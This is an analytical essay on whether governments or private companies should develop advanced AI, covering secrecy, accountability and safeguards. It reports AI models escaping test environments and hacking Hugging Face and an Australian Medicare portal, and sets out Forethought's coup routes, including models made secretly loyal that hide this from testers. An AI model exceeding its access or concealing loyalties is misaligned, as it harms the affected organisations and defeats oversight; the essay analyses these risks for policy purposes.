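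One reader of the version that Bostrom published on LessWrong, an online forum, objected that the model would legitimise a huge windfall for founders and early investors who had made the world less safe. The reader had turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic at a valuation of $1 billion, so as not to add to the danger from AI. Bostrom replied that there should be a presumption against confiscating gains from people who had invested under the existing rules. He added that governments could still tax the largest gains more heavily, for instance by an extra 10 per cent on those above $1 trillion. His reply addresses founders' wealth better than their influence, since a founder who pays more tax can keep the same votes in the company.

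Another reader argued that the profit motive corrupts companies and gave tobacco and fossil fuels as examples. Bostrom answered that officials, university department heads and charity executives also misuse their positions, so the objection holds only if companies are worse. He did not expect academic research on corruption to settle this. He thought the answer might depend on who was likely to run a particular company or government project. If so, private development is hard to defend as a general rule, because the people in charge can change.

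Bostrom also faced the complaint that he had merely given a name to letting companies do as they wish. He replied that governments would regulate the companies, perhaps very closely, and could watch for a company that tried to use its AI to seize power. He added that a government laboratory might try the same thing and would have no separate host government to watch it.

One objection concerned China, where investors have weaker legal protection and the state interferes more in companies. Bostrom replied that a Chinese company would count as an example of his model only if its investors had reasonable assurances, so in his view the problem makes a Chinese version less likely but no less desirable. This reply is true by definition, but it does not solve the practical problem. If China cannot offer credible property rights, the model may restrain only the American side of a race.

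### The free-market case against state control

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, worries less about AGI than about ordinary political abuse. In June 2026 he argued against every form of state ownership of AI companies, from nationalisation to small shareholdings.

He argues first that innovation benefits from having many firms try different methods and products, and from letting the failures close, because nobody knows in advance which will succeed. If the government owned part of the industry, officials would have to decide which firms and technical approaches to support. The public had never heard of some of today's leading AI firms a few years ago, and a planner could easily have missed them. The American Conservative's *Copying China to Defend America?* adds that a state stake can protect a company from failure. The US government's initial 9.9 per cent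 stake in Intel may mark the chipmaker as too big to fail, which would remove much of the risk that makes it spend carefully.

This argument is convincing for most products, but for AGI it can also support government development, because someone who fears losing control of AI may be glad if a government project is slow. Slowness is a clear disadvantage only if a less careful rival is close behind.

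Thierer is more persuasive on speech and political abuse. Within about a year, the Trump administration acquired stakes in a dozen companies, some through "golden shares" that carry special rights over a company's decisions. It used its golden share in US Steel to keep an unprofitable Illinois plant open. Officials with similar influence over an AI company could press it to change what its models tell people about politics. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, calls a state stake a "backdoor remote control" over the models' outputs. Its members have an interest in keeping the state out, but the US Steel case shows that officials do use such rights.

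Some of the other evidence is also a problem for private development. Brendan Carr, who chairs the Federal Communications Commission, has threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war and over talk-show hosts' comments about Trump. Thierer also describes the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set airline routes and fares. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter appointed to reform it, found that it protected the airlines so thoroughly that abolishing it was the only effective remedy. In both cases a regulator supervised private companies, which is the arrangement that development under outside checks relies on. These cases are therefore evidence against giving officials wide discretion over AI companies, whether or not the government owns them.

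Thierer would prefer broad taxes and generally applicable regulations, which leave less room for favouritism. But the state would have no veto unless one of those general rules allowed officials to stop a dangerous model. *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (R Street Institute, 2026), which he and Nicholas Thielman published in September, also attacks a bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence. A ban would give officials great power over computing, but unlike state development, it would leave a government that obeyed it with no superintelligence to abuse.

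### Does competition reward haste?

The heads of AI companies have given people reason to doubt that competition is safe. According to Townhall's *GOP Attempts to Slow Pace of AI and Data Center Overreaction* (2026), Amodei's September plan for slower progress would place outside evaluators inside each frontier company, have companies in democracies agree on common safety standards, and have democracies coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible. If companies could easily slow down alone, Amodei would have had less need to ask for coordination. Townhall, a conservative outlet that opposed the plan, quotes a former Palantir executive who suspects that the motive is to leave Anthropic and OpenAI as a duopoly by imposing rules too costly for start-ups. Even if he is right about the motive, companies may be moving too fast.

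Apart from any effect on speed, having more developers raises the chance that one of them builds a system that escapes control, and one such failure might be enough for a catastrophe. It also raises the chance that someone finds a reliable safety method the others could copy. Which effect is larger depends partly on whether well-behaved AI systems could contain a dangerous one. If they could not, fewer developers would be safer.

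Bostrom accepts that a leading developer may need to pause at a critical point, and that close competitors will make this hard. His model allows the government to address this worry by licensing a single company. Hadshar and Davidson suggest keeping several companies but requiring them to get a central body's approval before training significantly more capable models. The companies could then still compete to sell products without racing to the next level of capability. This seems a better compromise, though the central body would have a great deal of power over the industry.

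### A few companies already hold a lot of power

Schneier on Security's *On the Need for an AI Public Option* argues against entrusting AI solely to a small group of American companies. It accuses Facebook, for example, of lying about how it enabled Russian interference in the 2016 US election.

Selling shares to millions of people would not necessarily spread control. Bostrom notes that three asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about a quarter of the votes in S&P 500 companies. He compares them to elected politicians, who also decide on behalf of many others. But most savers probably choose a fund for its fees and returns, with little thought for how it will vote.

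These are good reasons to distrust the present companies, but they do not show that a single government project would be better. Several companies can expose one another's mistakes and hire away one another's dissatisfied staff, and the state can regulate all of them. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues similarly that having several projects would remove much of the worry about a dominant one. The objection to companies becomes much stronger if one pulls far ahead, because its rivals could then do little to restrain it.

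### When the state is inattentive

The case for outside checks assumes that the state uses its veto. In the invented example at the start of this section, government officials examined every dangerous project and wrongly approved one in five. If they failed to notice half of the dangerous projects, they would let through 60 per cent of them. With three companies, a dangerous project would then go ahead about 29 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a government project whose error rate had not changed.

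Washington's record in 2026 does not rule this out, since companies could still decline to show officials their new models before release. When officials do intervene, small firms may suffer most from the lack of procedures that Cato complained about. Instapundit's *America’s AI Regulation Should Be Rooted in Free Enterprise Principles* quotes the economic commentator James Pethokoukis, who thinks the informal national-security review of new models is risky for a wealthy company and impossible for a start-up that publishes its models. A badly run check could therefore drive out some of the competitors that keep power from concentrating.

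A government that supervises badly would probably also develop AI badly, so comparing poorly supervised companies with a competent government project is too generous to the state. Hadshar and Davidson expect good versions of both arrangements to be possible in the same circumstances, because both require the US government to do its job well. If it doesn't, private companies may race unchecked, whereas a government project may be run by a single set of unchecked leaders. The race is worse if the main danger is losing control of AI, but the unchecked leaders are worse if the main danger is a dictatorship.

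## Secrecy: what each kind of developer hides and discloses

Outsiders can check a developer only if they can find out what it is doing. Both governments and companies keep secrets about AI, and some of those secrets are justified. Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without its safeguards, so few people want developers to publish the weights of a very dangerous model. Hiding a failed safety test, a break-in or a new capability is harder to defend, because it protects the developer from criticism at least as much as it protects the public from model theft. The two kinds of secrecy can overlap, since an attacker may learn from a full account of a break-in how to repeat it, but a developer can usually disclose that a break-in happened without explaining how it was done.

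### The tools of secrecy

The table compares a US government project with a private American company.

| | Government project | Private company |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for withholding information | Classification, and exemptions from freedom-of-information law | No general duty to publish in the first place |
| Who may know | People with a security clearance and a need to know | Whomever the managers choose |
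| Risk to someone who leaks | Prison, under the Espionage Act | Dismissal and a lawsuit; prison for stealing trade secrets |
| Who can demand answers | Courts, inspectors general, committees of Congress | Courts, regulators, committees of Congress |
| When secrecy ends | After 25 years by default, with many exceptions | Whenever the company chooses, or never |

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, but it does not apply to private companies. If AI development moved into government, the act would apply, though three of its nine exemptions would probably cover most of an AGI project's files. These exemptions protect classified information, officials' internal advice before a decision, and trade secrets that companies have given to an agency. A project that officials and companies ran together could use all three.

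President Obama's 2009 order on classification forbids US officials to classify information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to prevent embarrassment. But the officials who decide may be the ones with something to hide, and members of the public cannot challenge the classification of a document they don't know exists. Inspectors general and congressional committees can examine classified material if they know what to ask for.

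Companies rely more on contracts to keep information secret. Until 2024, OpenAI had departing employees sign agreements not to criticise the company, and it released them from those agreements only after the press reported the practice. An employee who tells a journalist about a failed test may be fired and sued, while an official who reveals a classified test result may go to prison. A government project would therefore probably have fewer leaks, including leaks about its own failures.

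Companies also choose which research to publish. Willison (2024) reproduces an early argument from OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever that the company should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He reasoned that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous group that had enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. This is a serious argument for keeping some research private. But Sutskever also thought that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short term "for recruitment purposes", and a company that shares its research for that reason can stop once it no longer needs help recruiting.

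### The argument against training AGI in secret

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that no one should build AGI secretly. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he defines AGI as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies already keep new capabilities to themselves for a while. He guessed that three to nine months typically pass before they announce one.
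2. The leaders of an AGI project will want to wait longer, because they will fear a public backlash, faster competition or an order to stop. They will also find it easier to wait, since a project that automates its research needs fewer people who might talk.
3. They will tell the White House. A president who learned of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who already knew would regard the whistleblower as a traitor.
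4. A few dozen people will then have to work out whether the AI is trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and officials will decide which of their warnings to take seriously.
5. In a hurry, they will probably miss at least one fault that the AI itself tries to hide. Once the AI is more capable than people and has wide access to computer systems, one such fault could be catastrophic.
6. If the AI is in fact obedient, the same few people could use it to take over the country. Even well-meaning leaders might be tempted to use it to avoid a trial for risks they had taken earlier.

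The third step matters most for the choice between governments and companies. The case for private development relies on the state as a separate check, but Kokotajlo expects company leaders and the president to keep the secret together. If they do, private ownership would provide little protection. Government ownership wouldn't provide much either, because he expects the White House to avoid bringing in many outside experts for fear of leaks.

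Events have supported the first step. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that some of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. One of them was more capable than GPT‑5.6 Sol, and OpenAI described it as an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. The later steps are more speculative. Kokotajlo accepts that AGI would be hard to conceal if training it required live contact with millions of customers, and the fifth step would be much less worrying if AI proved easy to control.

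He used to oppose openness because he thought it would intensify the race and help whoever cut the most corners. He now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever anyone announces. He proposes that company heads promise not to train AGI in secret. Once a developer's models reach a set level, it would start publishing its best internal test results, give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models it uses internally, and publish a safety case, a document explaining why it believes it is not endangering the public. Employees could criticise the safety case publicly without approval. He does not want developers to publish weights or code.

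Kokotajlo estimates that these measures would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into examining the safety case. The same small group would still make the decisions, but with better information.

### The reply from security

The main objection is that an open project is easier to steal from, and companies may already be unable to protect their weights from a determined state. Kokotajlo's plan keeps the weights secret, but a spy among the 10,000 researchers could still collect a model's answers and use them to train an imitation. Published test results would also show rivals which goals were achievable, and might frighten a hostile government into sabotage.

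Kokotajlo replies that people exaggerate this drawback, especially project leaders and officials. He expects the Chinese government to learn most of the secrets by spying, so secrecy would mainly keep information from the American public. The Manhattan Project hid the atomic bomb from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He adds that a safety case would do little to speed up a rival.

Kokotajlo's historical example is good, but it is only one case, and Soviet success in the 1940s does not guarantee Chinese success now. His reply also applies only to rivals with excellent spies. A small developer or a criminal group might learn things from a public announcement that it could never have stolen. Openness is therefore riskier if the main worry is the spread of dangerous AI to many groups than if it is a race with China. American officials usually cite China as the reason for urgency, and Kokotajlo's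 reply is fairly strong when China is the rival.

A secret project could instead try to share information better internally. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that technical staff in a government project report regularly to its board, auditors and risk monitors. They would also report whenever the project scales up its training by a set amount or a model shows a capability on an agreed list. Staff who objected to a decision could have a representative put their case anonymously, and the project would have to resolve the complaint as well as record it. For emergencies, she suggests copying CRITIC, the system that American agencies use to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time this intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

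This would help if project leaders might otherwise not hear about a danger. It would help much less if they knew about the danger and carried on, because only people in the project or the government would receive the report.

### What companies publish about their models

The most systematic evidence on corporate openness comes from a yearly index. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources that go into a model (such as data and computing power), 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects. Some directly concern secrecy, including whether a company discloses its protections against theft, its largest government contracts, major security incidents and its whistleblower policy.

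Seven companies submitted reports on themselves. The researchers compiled reports on the other six, including Anthropic, from public documents. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4 per cent of the time. Companies could then challenge the results or supply more information, which raised scores by almost 10 points on average. The results therefore partly reflect how much effort a company put into the exercise.

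The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each earned at most three of the 34 points for disclosing the resources behind their models. The most open companies mainly sell to other businesses, and none of them leads the race to AGI.

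The average had been 58 in 2024, according to Wan and colleagues, but the fall is a poor measure of how much more secretive companies became. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) gives the same reason for treating the comparison with caution. The mix of companies also changed. Alibaba (26), DeepSeek (32), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14) were new in 2025. Without them the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall.

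Some of the decline seems real. AI21 Labs disclosed its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) adds that the share of companies willing to submit a report fell from 74 to 30 per cent.

The index has other limits. It measures what companies disclose, so a company could earn a point for disclosing weak protections. It covers models from around May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, so it doesn't show how open the companies were about their 2026 models. It also covers only companies, so there is no government score to compare with theirs.

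Developers usually publish a system card with each major model, describing the model's capabilities, risks and safeguards. Wan and colleagues found that companies tended to publish such evaluations but often gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data, although a model can do well on a test because it has already seen the answers. Because system cards normally accompany a release, a company can use a powerful model internally for months without publishing one, which worries Kokotajlo.

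### How long the news took in 2026

Two incidents at OpenAI show how quickly a company reports an accident. In both, models under test got into another organisation's computers without permission. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* give the dates for the Hugging Face incident. The other incident involved a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on papers released to the Australian parliament, gives most of the dates for it.

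| Event | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | 11–13 July | 18 June (19 June in Australia) |
| OpenAI discovers it | 19 July, suspicious activity; 20 July, probable link to Hugging Face | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the affected party | 20 July | 10 September |
| Public learns of the breach | 16 July, from Hugging Face | 24 September, from the prime minister |
| Public learns of OpenAI's role | 21 July, from OpenAI | 24 September, from the prime minister |

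OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and told the public a day later. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack and reported it to the police, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it quiet. In the Australian case, nobody outside the company had noticed the incident, and the public did not learn of it for 98 days. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) dates the announcement to 24 September. Two incidents at one company cannot establish a pattern, but they are consistent with the suspicion that companies disclose faster when someone else has already found the problem.

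OpenAI took up to 55 of the 98 days to notice the Medicare breach and at least another 29 to report it. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reported that Kwon apologised to the inquiry on 6 October and said the company had learned to report sooner, even with partial information.

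The Australian government was responsible for the remaining 14 days of delay. OpenAI had written to an address for tips from the public, and staff did not see the email until the next afternoon. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not hear about it for nine days, and the public learned of it five days later. Some delay was justified because officials needed to confirm and repair the weakness. But in the released messages, staff also worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready.

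The discovery dates in the table make OpenAI look better than it should, because it had earlier warnings. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team noticed in late May that models were getting out of their test environment and onto the internet. A monitoring tool raised another alarm on 27 June, and the on-call staff decided to let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

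OpenAI disclosed these warnings itself, which counts in its favour. It also asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the incident, and they published 91 pages. But OpenAI limited their review to 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Both warnings came before that period, so the public had to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of the most embarrassing part of the story.

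Hugging Face's announcement also led to disclosures by other companies. It prompted OpenAI to review old tests, and OpenAI found the Australian breaches during that review. By October the company had notified more than 100 organisations of security incidents involving its AI agents, and it said the review was costing more than $500,000 a day. Within weeks of Hugging Face's announcement, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. Anthropic's announcement of 30 July covered three organisations and tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported, so the public learned of the earliest tests about three months after they took place.

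Most of these disclosures were voluntary. The EU requires providers to report serious accidents, but The Next Web points out that the duty may not cover a model a company never put on the market.

### What governments publish

Public developers can be more open than any leading company. In Switzerland, a public consortium trained a national model, Apertus, on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code, which Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) calls unusual. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests designed for German public bodies, graded the documentation of 39 models against 21 questions based on the EU's AI Act. The larger version of Apertus came first with 38 points out of 42, against an average of about 27.

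Apertus shows that a publicly owned model can be open. But its developers were not trying to win a military race, and they designed it with the AI Act in mind. A government that built AGI to stay ahead of China would have much stronger reasons to hide its work.

In the United States, most civilian agencies must publish a yearly inventory of how they use AI. A presidential order introduced the requirement in 2020, and White House guidance kept it in April 2025. The guidance exempts the Defence Department and the intelligence agencies from listing individual uses, and it excludes national security systems at other agencies. The inventories therefore cover many small uses of AI, such as sorting letters, but omit the Pentagon, by far the largest customer. For example, the public knows only from press reports that the NSA uses Mythos.

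An inventory also lists uses rather than accidents, and it would tell the public little about a government laboratory that trained its own models. The US task force is planning an incident-reporting system that, as Stan describes it, should give the government early warning of breaches and other problems at AI companies. The public would benefit only indirectly unless officials passed the warnings on. Officials do not always share even routine documents. The White House, for example, withheld its framework for testing models.

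Legislatures can force more disclosure. The Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages on 23 November, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. Without them, the public would know much less about the government's own delays. But the Medicare portal held health statistics, and if an AI model had broken into a defence network instead, ministers would probably have refused a request like Payman's on security grounds.

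### What can be compared

A count of known accidents cannot show whether governments or companies are the safer developers of AI. If a company and a classified government project each had 20 serious accidents, and the public heard about ten of the company's and one of the government's, the company would appear ten times as dangerous even though the two were equally safe. To correct for this, outsiders would need to know what share of its accidents each developer discloses, which they cannot know for a classified project. A clean public record for government AI is therefore weak evidence of safety, though it is not evidence of hidden disasters either.

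The record for companies is incomplete too. Kwon accepted that the Medicare breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not reported it. But companies have less control than governments over what others say about them. Hugging Face announced the July attack before it knew who was responsible, and found out because OpenAI identified itself. If the models had belonged to a secret government programme, officials could have classified the episode, and Hugging Face might still not know who was responsible.

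Judging by the rules, which anyone can compare, a classified project can hide more from the public than a company can and punish leaks more severely. Readers can also use the Australian papers to compare how quickly governments and companies pass on news of the same incident. Civilian public projects such as Apertus can be compared with companies' models, though this reveals little about how a military project would behave.

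Historians can now examine accidents with older technologies that governments once kept secret, but similar evidence about AI may come too late to help. Under the 25-year default for declassification, classified records from a project that began in 2027 would start to open in 2052.

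## Accountability and protection against a seizure of power

Information about a developer's conduct does little good unless someone can use it to demand an explanation, punish wrongdoing or remove the people in charge. In the United States, different people hold these powers over a government project and over a private company.

| Power | Over a government project | Over a private company |
|---|---|---|
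| Demand an explanation | Congress, courts, inspectors general | Regulators, courts, Congress, the company's directors |
| Punish | Congress, by cutting funds; courts, within limits | Regulators, courts, customers, staff who leave |
| Remove those in charge | Voters, Congress, the president | Directors, shareholders |

### Checks on a government project

Voters can remove a government, but elections are an imprecise way to supervise an AI laboratory. Someone who likes a president's tax policy but dislikes the AGI project has only one vote to cover both. US presidential elections are also four years apart, and a second-term president cannot run again.

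Between elections, Congress can refuse to fund a project, summon officials and impeach a president. Conviction requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which has never convicted a president, so cutting the budget is the more practical threat.

Inspectors general are watchdogs inside federal agencies. Under a 1978 law, they can read their agency's records, demand documents from outsiders and take complaints from whistleblowers. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Pentagon's inspector general could cover an AGI project structured as a defence contract. Congress would receive findings twice a year, and the public would see them within 60 days, except for anything that endangered national security. But the defence secretary can block an investigation that touches intelligence or operational plans, as long as Congress is told. The president can also dismiss inspectors general. Trump dismissed about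 17 in January 2025. A federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate the eight who had sued.

Two legal doctrines limit how far courts can hold the federal government accountable. Under sovereign immunity, nobody can sue it for damages unless Congress has consented. Congress has consented to suits over many kinds of negligence, but not over decisions that involve policy judgement. A decision to train a risky model would probably count as one of these. The state secrets privilege lets the government withhold evidence whose disclosure would harm national security, which sometimes ends the case.

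The Supreme Court set out the modern form of the state secrets privilege in 1953, in a case brought by three widows over the crash of a military aircraft. The Air Force had refused to show the accident report even to the judge. The families obtained the report about half a century later. It described poor maintenance, and they argued that it contained no military secrets, though an appeals court declined to find that the government had deceived the judges. An AGI project could invoke the same privilege after an accident, and outsiders would find it just as hard to tell whether the secret was real.

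Prosecutors can charge officials who commit crimes, but the president is largely protected from prosecution. In 2024 the Supreme Court gave presidents absolute immunity for using their core constitutional powers and at least presumptive immunity for other official acts. A president can also pardon subordinates for federal crimes.

### Checks on a company

A company has no sovereign immunity, so people it injures can sue. A judge can order it to hand over an internal accident report, even one that contains trade secrets. However, the threat of a lawsuit deters small harms better than catastrophes, because a company cannot pay more than it owns.

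A company's directors can dismiss its chief executive, at least on paper. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been candid with it. Most of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. In this case the employees had more power than the board, and they used it to undo an act of oversight. Shareholders can have even less power than directors. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes, so the other shareholders cannot remove him.

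Threatening to resign gives staff power over a company only while the company needs them. If AI systems learn to do AI research, that threat will no longer worry the managers. The same is true of officials in a government laboratory.

A company that works for the armed forces can also share some of the state's protection from lawsuits. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that a military contractor is generally not liable for a faulty design if the government approved the specifications, the equipment met them and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. In 2010 an appeals court dismissed a suit against a Boeing subsidiary by men who said it had helped the CIA fly them to places where interrogators tortured them, because the judges thought a trial would risk exposing state secrets. So private ownership makes much less difference to accountability when the work is secret.

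### Laws that exempt military and national-security work

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems that companies or public bodies supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. A developer that sells the same system to an army and to the public must still obey the act, because the system's purpose is not exclusively military.

Public bodies also face smaller penalties for the civilian AI that the act does cover. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. The maximum fine for most breaches by the EU's own institutions is €750,000, and each member state decides how far regulators may fine its public authorities.

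California's frontier AI law took effect in January 2026. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state within 15 days and send it regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes any "lawful activity of the federal government". New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, puts similar duties on large developers, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

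A US government AGI project would escape these laws even if they contained no exemption, because states cannot regulate federal agencies without the consent of Congress. For example, an Illinois law forbids both private firms and the state's own agencies from using AI in hiring in ways that discriminate, but it cannot bind the Pentagon.

Legislators have a reason for such exemptions, since publishing a weapon's safety framework would help an enemy. But they could require military developers to report to a committee with security clearances instead of to the public, which would keep the framework secret without removing the duty to report. The armed forces currently follow mostly internal directives on AI, which the executive branch can rewrite on its own.

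### Promises that either side can withdraw

Anthropic's safety policy has become less strict. In an early version, Anthropic warned that it might need research breakthroughs before it could show a model to be safe. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, the company accepted that this implied a commitment to pause if its models became too capable for the available evidence to show they were safe. A later version allowed it to lower its safeguards if a less careful rival was getting ahead. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead.

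Anthropic's change to its earlier pledge is defensible if a pause by one company would only let a more reckless one take over. But nobody outside Anthropic could have stopped the change, including people who had trusted the company because of the pledge.

President Biden's 2023 order was just as easy to undo, and Trump revoked it less than 15 months after it was issued. It applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 floating-point operations, a measure of total arithmetic. Developers had to tell the government about their plans to train such models, their safety tests, and their protections against serious hazards, but they did not have to run any particular test.

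A promise is harder to withdraw when someone else has to agree. Congress would have to vote to repeal a statute, and one party to a contract usually cannot rewrite it alone. But a contract gives only limited protection. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon could not simply delete the company's two conditions, but it could punish the company and buy from suppliers that did not insist on them.

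### The White House Accord

The accord of September 2026 asks companies to set up a series of checks on themselves. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* lists the signatories as Trump, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

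The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the accord's text. The internal controls focus on cyber, biological and chemical dangers and on preventing models from hacking other systems. The internal team must fix any faults it finds, and an independent committee of the company's directors must make sure someone acts on the reports from the team and the outside auditor.

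On 3 December 2026, officials and the companies agreed on dates, according to CNA (2026). By 31 December, each company should form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for its internal controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls, and its board committee will "aim to" meet to review compliance. The date for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the date for setting the standards they will check.

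The outside audit is the most valuable of these checks, because developers currently do much of their own testing. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord sets no common testing method and creates no government-appointed auditor. Each company can choose and pay the firm that examines it, and the companies will write the standards together. Companies also pay their financial auditors, but a public body inspects those auditors, and executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison.

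Trump called the accord "morally binding". A company that broke it would embarrass itself, and if it had misled customers about its controls, the FTC might be able to bring a case for deception. Otherwise the accord gives nobody outside the company any power to punish it or remove its managers. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told AP that reducing the risks would take robust legal liability and regulation. The accord allows that Congress might later turn the steps into law, and companies that already have auditors and board committees would have less reason to resist.

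The accord is about models that misbehave. Its list of dangers does not include a chief executive or president using an obedient model to take power, and the government made no promises about its own use of AI.

### Three routes to a coup

Most of these checks work after the event, so they depend on voters, judges and legislators still having power when the wrongdoing comes to light, and a successful coup would take that power away. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power in a country, including an established democracy. This AI would be far more capable than present systems. It would outdo the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers, and could control robots that replace soldiers.

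More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. Some needed only a few battalions, because the plotters kept other forces from intervening. But they all needed human accomplices, and soldiers in mature democracies rarely agree to take part. Forethought describes three ways AI could remove this obstacle.

**Open loyalty to leaders.** Even a dictator relies on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. AI systems that replaced them could obey a single person. In one of Forethought's examples, a government facing a dangerous rival hurries to replace soldiers with robots. Developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority, so the robots follow some illegal orders. In a company, managers might replace senior engineers with AI systems that carry out any lawful instruction, however unethical. These obedient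 AI engineers could secretly tamper with the systems that an army later buys.

**Secret loyalties.** Forethought thinks the leaders of AI developers are the people most likely to plant a secret loyalty, and describes how a chief executive might do it:

1. The chief executive replaces most of the research staff with AI systems that obey him.
2. He orders them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him.
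3. Each generation passes the loyalty on to its successor and helps to hide it from testers.
4. The armed forces buy equipment that these models designed or control.
5. When he gives the order, the equipment seizes power for him.

After the first step, no other human needs to know about the secret loyalty. A senior official, an employee or a foreign spy could also plant one. In another of Forethought's stories, the president puts an AGI project under state control, but the head of the project makes military systems loyal to himself and surrounds the White House with robots.

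A few people could have exclusive access to the most capable AI. A president might centralise AI development on security grounds, then use the best models to plan election campaigns, find legal loopholes and prosecute opponents selectively. If the armed forces already relied on robots, the president could also hack the robots. A chief executive might use exclusive access to build automated factories faster than anyone else. In Forethought's example, the government tries to break up such a company, and the chief executive has the factories make small drones that attack senior officials.

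A head of state is better placed to seize power using AI that is openly loyal to him, because he already commands the army and has a respectable reason to want its machines to obey him. A chief executive controls the models' training, so he is better placed to make them secretly loyal. A centralised government project would put both the laboratory and the army under the same president, who could then try either method.

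None of this is possible with present systems. Researchers have trained models that hide their aims, but the deception is basic and easy to find, and planting a loyalty in a major product would currently involve too many people to stay secret. Detection may improve as fast as concealment. Forethought calls the risk "alarmingly high" but gives no number, and believes countermeasures could make it very low.

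### Safeguards for governments and for companies

Which safeguards are most useful depends on who might attempt a coup. The table sorts Forethought's main proposals by the developer that could best apply them.

| Danger | Government | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty to leaders | Divide command of military AI among several people; forbid partisan use of government AI | Train models to obey the law; publish the rules they follow |
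| Secret loyalties | Buy military AI from several independent developers | Let outsiders audit models, training data and code; have several people review each change |
| Exclusive access | Give Congress and all major parties information about the most capable models | Share models with staff and auditors; log and monitor use, including by executives |

Companies could also take a digital fingerprint of each finished model, a short code calculated from its weights, and store copies of the fingerprint in several places. If the model's fingerprint later differed from the stored copies, someone would have altered the model. This would catch tampering after training but not a loyalty planted during it, so auditors also need to see the training data and code.

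Buying AI systems from several developers makes an army safer only if those systems can stop one another. Suppose each developer has a 2 per cent chance of supplying machines with a secret loyalty. An army that buys from four developers instead of one raises the chance that some of its machines are disloyal from 2 per cent to almost 8 per cent, but those machines would probably make up only part of the force. The army is safer if the rest of the force can and will resist them, but in greater danger if a few rogue battalions are enough to seize power. The suppliers must also be independent. If they all used the same company's AI to design their products, a single secret loyalty could spread through the entire force.

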